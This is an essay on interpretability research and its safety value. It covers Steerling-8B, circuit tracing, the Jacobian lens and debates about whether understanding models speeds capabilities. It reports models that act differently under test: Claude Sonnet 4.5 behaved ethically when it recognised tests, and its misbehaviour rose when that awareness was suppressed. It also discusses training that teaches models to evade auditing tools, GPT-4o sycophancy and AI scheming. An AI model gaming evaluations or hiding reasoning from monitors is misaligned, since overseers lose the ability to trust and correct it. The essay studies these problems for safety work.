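Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that developers would have to train for interpretability if they wanted it. The company Guide Labs has done this with language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes its 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B. The company first labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts that people can understand. It then inserted a concept module just before the model's output step and trained the whole system together.

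The module splits the model's internal activity *h* into three parts:

*h* = *k* + *u* + *ε*

Here *k* comes from the labelled concepts, *u* from further concepts that the model learns during training, and *ε* is whatever remains. The output step is linear, so the score for each possible next word is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions. People can see how much each concept added to a word's score, and can turn a concept up or down to change the output.

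Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that four measures improved as the company increased the computing power used to train such models about a thousandfold. Larger models were better at detecting the labelled concepts and at keeping them separate from the discovered ones. More training data brought the concepts closer to the meanings people had given them. The share of each prediction that passed through the concepts also grew. Trends fitted to small models closely predicted three of the four results for Steerling-8B, and the fourth was better than predicted. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

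This is good evidence that interpretability does not have to get worse with scale. It doesn't confirm Olah's curve, which was about models without special training, and Guide Labs attributes its result to the training method. A forum commenter on *Steerling-8B* warned that training a model to match human labels might make it look interpretable without the labelled concepts affecting its decisions. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had described a similar danger. The exact sum partly answers this concern, because the concepts do contribute to every score. But a concept could carry information that its label doesn't cover. The sum also explains only the last step. The concept module holds 4% of the parameters, and most of the computation happens earlier, in the part of the model that determines which concepts to activate.

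### How much researchers can explain

For ordinary language models, the closest thing to reverse compilation is a method from Anthropic. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, including Olah, built a "replacement model" to get around superposition. They trained a second network to reproduce the output of the original model's neurons using a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then ran the model with these features in place of the neurons.

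The largest replacement for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next word as the original in 50% of cases. The researchers tested only words that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate would probably be higher on easier words. But the replacement kept the original's attention layers, which move information between words, and the method does not explain why the model moves the information it does. This result is well short of Goh's standard of a drop-in replacement with no loss of accuracy.

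To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add correction terms that make the replacement model's outputs match the original's exactly. These terms have no human meaning, so they stand for what the explanation leaves out. Matching outputs also don't prove that the two models reach the answer in the same way, a weakness Goh's definition shares. The researchers therefore draw a graph of how features influence one another and test it by changing the same features in the original model. Their default settings remove about 90% of the graph's nodes while losing 20% of the behaviour it explains. The smaller graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

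In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, using 30 million features. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then features for saying "Austin", though it also used some more direct shortcuts. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found that the model chose a rhyme before writing the line that ended with it, but they saw such planning in only about half the poems they examined.

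These are real explanations of a language model, one of the kinds of model that critics had told Olah would be different, but they are the successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Nobody has a good figure for the share of a frontier model's computation that people can explain, but by this account it is small.

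In July 2026 Anthropic researchers published a method with a narrower aim. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a "Jacobian lens" that picks out the concepts a model is ready to put into words. For each layer, the researchers calculate

*J* = E[∂*h*_final / ∂*h*]

where *h* is the model's activity at that layer, *h*_final is its activity at the last layer for the same word or a later one, and E is an average over many positions in 1,000 prompts. *J* therefore measures how a small change at one layer would typically affect what the model goes on to say. Multiplying the model's current activity by *J* and passing the result through the model's own output step gives a ranked list of words. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens could show the model noticing a bug in some code or recognising a protein's function before it had written anything about them.

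Complex reasoning depends heavily on the concepts that the lens can read, and it suffers when researchers suppress them. But most of the model's features lie outside this set, and according to Anthropic, the model can still speak fluently, recall simple facts and use correct grammar without these concepts. The lens produces mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and it works best for ideas that fit into a single word or word fragment.

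Automation has removed part of Filan's objection. Researchers can now use a network to extract millions of features instead of inspecting neurons one at a time. Natural language autoencoders and agent systems such as Mechanist have also automated some of the interpretation, but people still do much of it. Lindsey and colleagues grouped related features by hand for their clearest diagrams. AI investigators in the auditing experiments often failed to use the tools' findings.

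The large laboratories have meanwhile moved away from trying to understand whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's team described its shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to specific problems in making AGI go well. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported that Anthropic's team had also shifted substantially, from decomposing models completely towards research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey attributes the change partly to urgent demand, because models have misbehaved in ways that need investigating and increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so people learn less from reading what they write.

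## Would better understanding make advanced AI safer, and is it the best use of effort?

Understanding a model could make it safer, but it could also help people build a stronger one before anyone knows how to control it. In *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Hubinger writes that interpretability probably does speed up capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do. Olah agreed that this was partly bad but was willing to bet that the good would outweigh it.

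### Faster progress

Olah's bet depended on whether people who understand their models can design better ones than automated methods such as neural architecture search, in which a program tries many network designs and keeps those that score best. If they can, AI advances faster, but the field also moves to deliberate design, which Olah expected to help considerably with safety. If they can't, there is no speed-up, and interpretability loses one of its benefits, though others such as auditing remain.

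Raymond Arnold, a commenter, found the argument clever and was wary of it partly for that reason. He described a world in which nobody can build general intelligence from models they don't understand at all. Moderate understanding might then be enough to build it but not to align it, meaning to make it reliably do what people want. In that world, interpretability research would lead people into a danger they would otherwise have avoided.

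Hubinger thought such a world unlikely, because evolution produced human intelligence by blind trial and error, and AI methods were already powerful without much understanding. He also argued that interpretability opens up some routes to AGI that are easier to make safe than others, and that if one of these is the shortest, even developers who care only about speed will take it. Olah added that deliberate design was still so far behind automated methods that interpretability would be useful well before it sped up AI progress.

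Shah did not think the argument was too clever. In most of science and engineering, he said, people make things work as intended by understanding the parts and putting them together deliberately. Better understanding therefore directly makes systems safer, while Arnold's danger is an indirect effect that needs extra assumptions. Shah added that if Arnold were right, alignment would look hopeless, because people would reach the dangerous stage before the safe one unless they raced through it or worked in secret. This overlooks the possibility that people could reach the dangerous stage and decide not to build anything yet. But that would take restraint from every capable developer, and Arnold still gave the danger a moderate probability.

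Byrnes thought the discussion was mixing two kinds of understanding. One is knowing what the weights and internal activity of a particular trained model do, which he considered great for safety. The other is knowing why a certain architecture or training method works well, which he considered useful mainly for capabilities. He expected the field to gain the second kind anyway, but thought researchers might not pursue the first unless people like Olah made it a priority.

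Olah answered that many people expect understanding trained models to lead to better designs. He had asked machine learning researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability, and almost all wanted it to show how to improve their models. He concluded that interpretability would grow much faster once it could do this. It would also start to help capabilities at that point, so the reform of machine learning that Olah hoped for depended partly on the effect that worried Arnold.

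Some of that effect has since appeared. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, lists several improvements that came from studying trained networks. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of examining image classifiers to find a record-setting one. More recently, the discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue patterns from earlier in the text, led to better versions of a rival architecture. Potts also counts informal analysis as interpretability, which makes the field's contribution look larger than it would under a strict definition.

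In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël (2023) cited induction heads as a warning and argued that interpretability would be too dangerous to publish once it became useful. In a later review of the essay, Charbel-Raphaël judged this worry mostly wrong because interpretability had not significantly boosted capabilities, but still thought it might one day lead to methods that learn from much less data.

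So far the speed-up has been small, as Olah expected. His claim that it would come with safer methods has less support. Engineers can use a discovery about induction heads to improve an architecture without designing the rest of the model deliberately or checking what it has learned.

### Useful systems and secure systems

In a follow-up post on Shah's view of engineering, Pace agreed that understanding helps people build useful systems, but denied that it necessarily makes those systems secure. In most fields, a badly built product breaks or does something silly. A badly built AI might instead be very good at pursuing a goal that conflicts with its builders'. Pace compared it to a bridge that looks for its own weak points, hides them from the engineers and waits for a chance to bring itself down.

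His main example is a prison where the staff give prisoners jobs around the buildings. If nobody watches them, the prisoners may use the time to make weapons or dig a tunnel. Suppose the staff start watching office block 17, where they reward good work and punish plotting. The work in block 17 improves, but the prisoners dig their tunnel in block 18 instead, so the staff are no safer than before.

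The watched block stands for the part of a model's reasoning that people understand, and the rewards and punishments stand for training. Pace noted that people can already see every weight in a network, so what matters is the level at which they understand it. A little more understanding may only push harmful reasoning to where people still can't follow it. But the example assumes that the prisoners already want to escape and that they react to being watched. If the staff watched block 17 secretly and punished nobody, the tunnel would stay where they could see it.

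In his reply, Shah challenged the assumption that there is an adversary. He accepted that people facing a powerful adversary need security, but thought developers should first aim not to create one. They could try to build AI that tries to do what people want. Failing that, they could limit its power or not build it. Securing a hostile system much more powerful than its makers should be the last resort. Developers would still need very reliable tools for spotting early signs of hostility, because a system whose hostility they missed by chance could become a real adversary. But at that stage, no system would yet be working hard to defeat the tools.

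All this depended on continuous takeoff, and Shah said his beliefs would change radically if he expected a sudden jump. Hubinger later gave a reason to be less reassured by gradual progress. On the podcast The Inside View in about 2021, he predicted that training a powerful system would cost so much that most people would use or copy the first successful one rather than risk their money on something new. Later systems would then share its faults, even if AI advanced gradually. Developers could still learn from weaker systems, as Shah hoped, but they would have to learn enough before the first powerful one appeared.

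### Auditing a model and training it to pass

The staff in Pace's prison analogy both watch and punish. Developers can use an interpretability tool to watch a model without punishing it, and this affects how far they can trust the results. In an invented example, developers train 1,000 models, and 100 of them have a dangerous fault. A tool catches 80 of the 100 and raises no false alarms. The developers discard those 80, which leaves 920 models, 20 of them faulty. The chance that a remaining model is faulty has fallen from 10% to about 2%.

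Now suppose the developers use the tool during training and penalise any model in which it finds the fault. Training can then either remove the fault or change it into a form the tool misses, and both avoid the penalty. If each happens in 40 of the 80 cases, 60 of the 1,000 models are still bad, and the tool detects none of them. Developers who still believe it catches 80% of faults will think nearly all their models are safe, when 6% are not.

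Even without such training, the 2% could be misleading, because the 20 bad models that remain may include the deceptive ones.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares interpretability to a test set, the examples researchers keep out of training to check what a model has really learned. He advises developers to be very hesitant about training production models directly on what the tools show. He also warns against using audit results too often to adjust the training process, because each adjustment leaks a little information about the test. Developers can discard a bad model and repeat the same training without causing this leak, but they cannot keep changing the method until the tool finds nothing. Amodei's advice conflicts with Olah's 2019 recommendation to give feedback on process, although Olah warned of the same danger. Olah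 gave feedback on drafts of Amodei's essay.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team is more willing to experiment. Its December 2025 post on how interpretability could help AGI go well describes ways of using a model's internals to influence training, such as blocking an unwanted concept while the model learns a new task. The team says enough training pressure breaks all such methods. It is most hopeful about nudging a model towards one solution instead of another, since modest pressure may be enough for that. Any such method also has to work better than simply improving the training data.

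Shah pointed out in a comment on Charbel-Raphaël's essay that this danger applies to any technique for building aligned models, because training against any check may teach a model to trick it. That is true, but developers who train only on behaviour can still use the internals as an independent check, which they lose if they train on both.

### Other research programmes

Whether interpretability was worth the effort also depends on what else researchers could have done. Shah surveyed the alternatives in the *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* (2020).

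The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked on theory. Much early writing on AI risk assumed that powerful AI would pursue its goals so effectively that ordinary engineering could not contain it, and that people might need guarantees close to proof. MIRI's work on embedded agency studied how an agent can reason about a world that it is part of, whereas standard theory places the agent outside that world. MIRI also wanted a strict version of corrigibility, which broadly means that a system lets people correct it or shut it down. Shah guessed that MIRI hoped to get this from a simple change to the system's goal. If MIRI's work had succeeded, it could have provided strong guarantees, but only for systems that fit the theory, and a trained network might not.

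Researchers working on human feedback assumed that people can recognise good behaviour. Developers could apply their methods to existing systems, but feedback can correct only what people notice. A system that learns from human examples can't outperform people unless it can tell their mistakes from what they wanted.

Other researchers tried to extend human judgement to tasks that are too hard for one person. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into parts and gives them to AI assistants. Developers then train a new AI to reproduce the combined answers and use it as the assistant in the next round. In debate, two AIs argue before a human judge, in the hope that exposing a lie is easier than telling one. Both methods assume that people can break complex tasks into small pieces, which many researchers doubted. The methods could provide a training signal for superhuman systems,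 but a good answer in training does not show why the model gave it.

Interpretability could help show why, so it partly supported these programmes as well as competing with them. Overseers want to know everything the model knows, and seeing what it is thinking makes it easier for testers to find situations in which it would misbehave. This assumed that people could read the networks well enough. Even then, interpretability only helps developers find problems, and they need another method to fix them.

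Like Hubinger, Shah doubted that the tools could deal with a model that was already deceptive. He thought they were more likely to prevent deception from arising. This makes them most valuable during training, when developers can also most easily make them unreliable by penalising what they show. Hubinger's plan for microscope AI largely avoids this problem, because developers would halt training instead.

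### How much understanding is enough?

By 2023, interpretability was popular enough for Charbel-Raphaël to argue that it was taking too many junior researchers away from better work. At the end of one advanced AI safety course that year, 14 of the 16 research projects were on interpretability. Charbel-Raphaël argued that for almost any safety goal, another method would probably work better. Looking for dangerous features also seemed misguided to Charbel-Raphaël, because a model may recognise guns or lies without ever using them.

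The essay's most troubling objection to auditing is quoted from Hubinger. A model that has never had a chance to seize power need not contain a plan for doing so, just as a factory cleaning robot need not have a plan for finding itself in a jungle. An auditor could therefore read such a model correctly and find no plan to seize power, even though the model might still do so if the chance came.

Charbel-Raphaël preferred tests for dangerous capabilities, technical work to support regulation and, above all, better coordination. Richard Ngo, another researcher, replied that nobody can list the uses of a scientific breakthrough in advance, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy on practical grounds. Shah expected interpretability to strengthen other methods, for instance by letting AI debaters criticise each other's internal reasoning. In the later review, Charbel-Raphaël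 was more hopeful about progress in interpretability, but still could not name a reverse-engineering technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical task on a realistic model.

The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on the same essay, argued that reverse-engineering a model from its smallest parts probably has to succeed very ambitiously to be useful. He estimated that explaining a model with a trillion parameters would take at least 200,000 pages. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a discussion among researchers, includes one argument for such a high standard. A sceptic roughly estimated that an explanation accounting for less than 98% of GPT-4's performance, measured against a very simple word predictor, would correspond to a model only as good as its predecessor, GPT-3.5. The missing 2% could include whatever made GPT-4 newly dangerous. A more hopeful participant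 replied that the important differences probably lie in a few crucial places, so a partial explanation could be enough if it covered them.

In 2025, Amodei still wanted an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems. He bet strongly that it would exist within five to ten years, but thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, and blind audits since then have fallen well short of that. Amodei also wanted export controls on chips to give democracies a lead over China, so that they could use part of it to work on interpretability. Olah had hoped that a similar lead would make microscope AI possible. Amodei makes a good case that interpretability would be valuable if it arrived in time, but this does not show that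 another researcher would achieve more by working on it than on something else.

Potts, who is optimistic about interpretability, conceded in August 2025 that it had no safety success story. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found the cause by looking inside the model. Potts wrote that someone whose livelihood depended on judging a model's risk should rely on a massive amount of adversarial testing in the near term, and also invest in interpretability for when those tests start to fail.

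### When models recognise the tests

Tests can fail because models notice them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an example from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers identified a direction in the model's internal activity associated with this awareness. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

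This is close to the success story that Potts could not find. It also suggests that looking at internals will become more valuable as models get better at recognizing tests. Developers can make tests more realistic, but Google DeepMind expects this to fail in the long term as models learn to recognize those too. Altering internal activity does not depend on a convincing test. The 8% gives developers good reason to distrust the 0%, but it is not a reliable estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, because the researchers only partly suppressed its awareness of being tested and the intervention may have had side effects.

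The experiment needed much less understanding than Olah had wanted in 2019. The researchers found the direction by comparing the model's activity on a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of work on them. Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind wrote the account, had already become pessimistic about full understanding. Introducing an interview with him in September 2025, Robert Wiblin said Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) recommends choosing a concrete safety goal and measuring progress on a related task that today's models can do.

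The team had learned this partly from its own mistakes. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them largely by how accurately they reproduced a model's activity, and later decided that this accuracy was a poor guide to their usefulness. Practical tests were more informative. For example, they showed that the team had been mostly wrong in predicting that detectors built from sparse autoencoders would work better on unfamiliar data.

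Nanda's team at Google DeepMind also has a narrower aim for audits than Olah, who hoped to check whether a model was safe to use. The team wants to explain particular bad actions, such as adding a security flaw to monitoring code, and work out whether the model was scheming or just confused. This requires evidence about one incident rather than proof that the model has no faults. Scheming calls for a much more serious response than confusion, but explaining an incident does not show whether an apparently well-behaved model is safe.

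A critical essay, *the pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026), objects that this approach rewards work that improves a score over work that produces understanding. Interpretability has to compete with methods that skip the work of looking inside a model. The Sonnet 4.5 case partly supports the objection, since altering the model's awareness of tests did not explain how it recognised them. Nanda's team does not want ambitious reverse-engineering to stop, and calls it one bet among several. But it argues that an additional researcher is more likely to make a difference by working on practical safety problems. The Sonnet 4.5 result is good evidence that such work can be useful before anyone fully understands a model.
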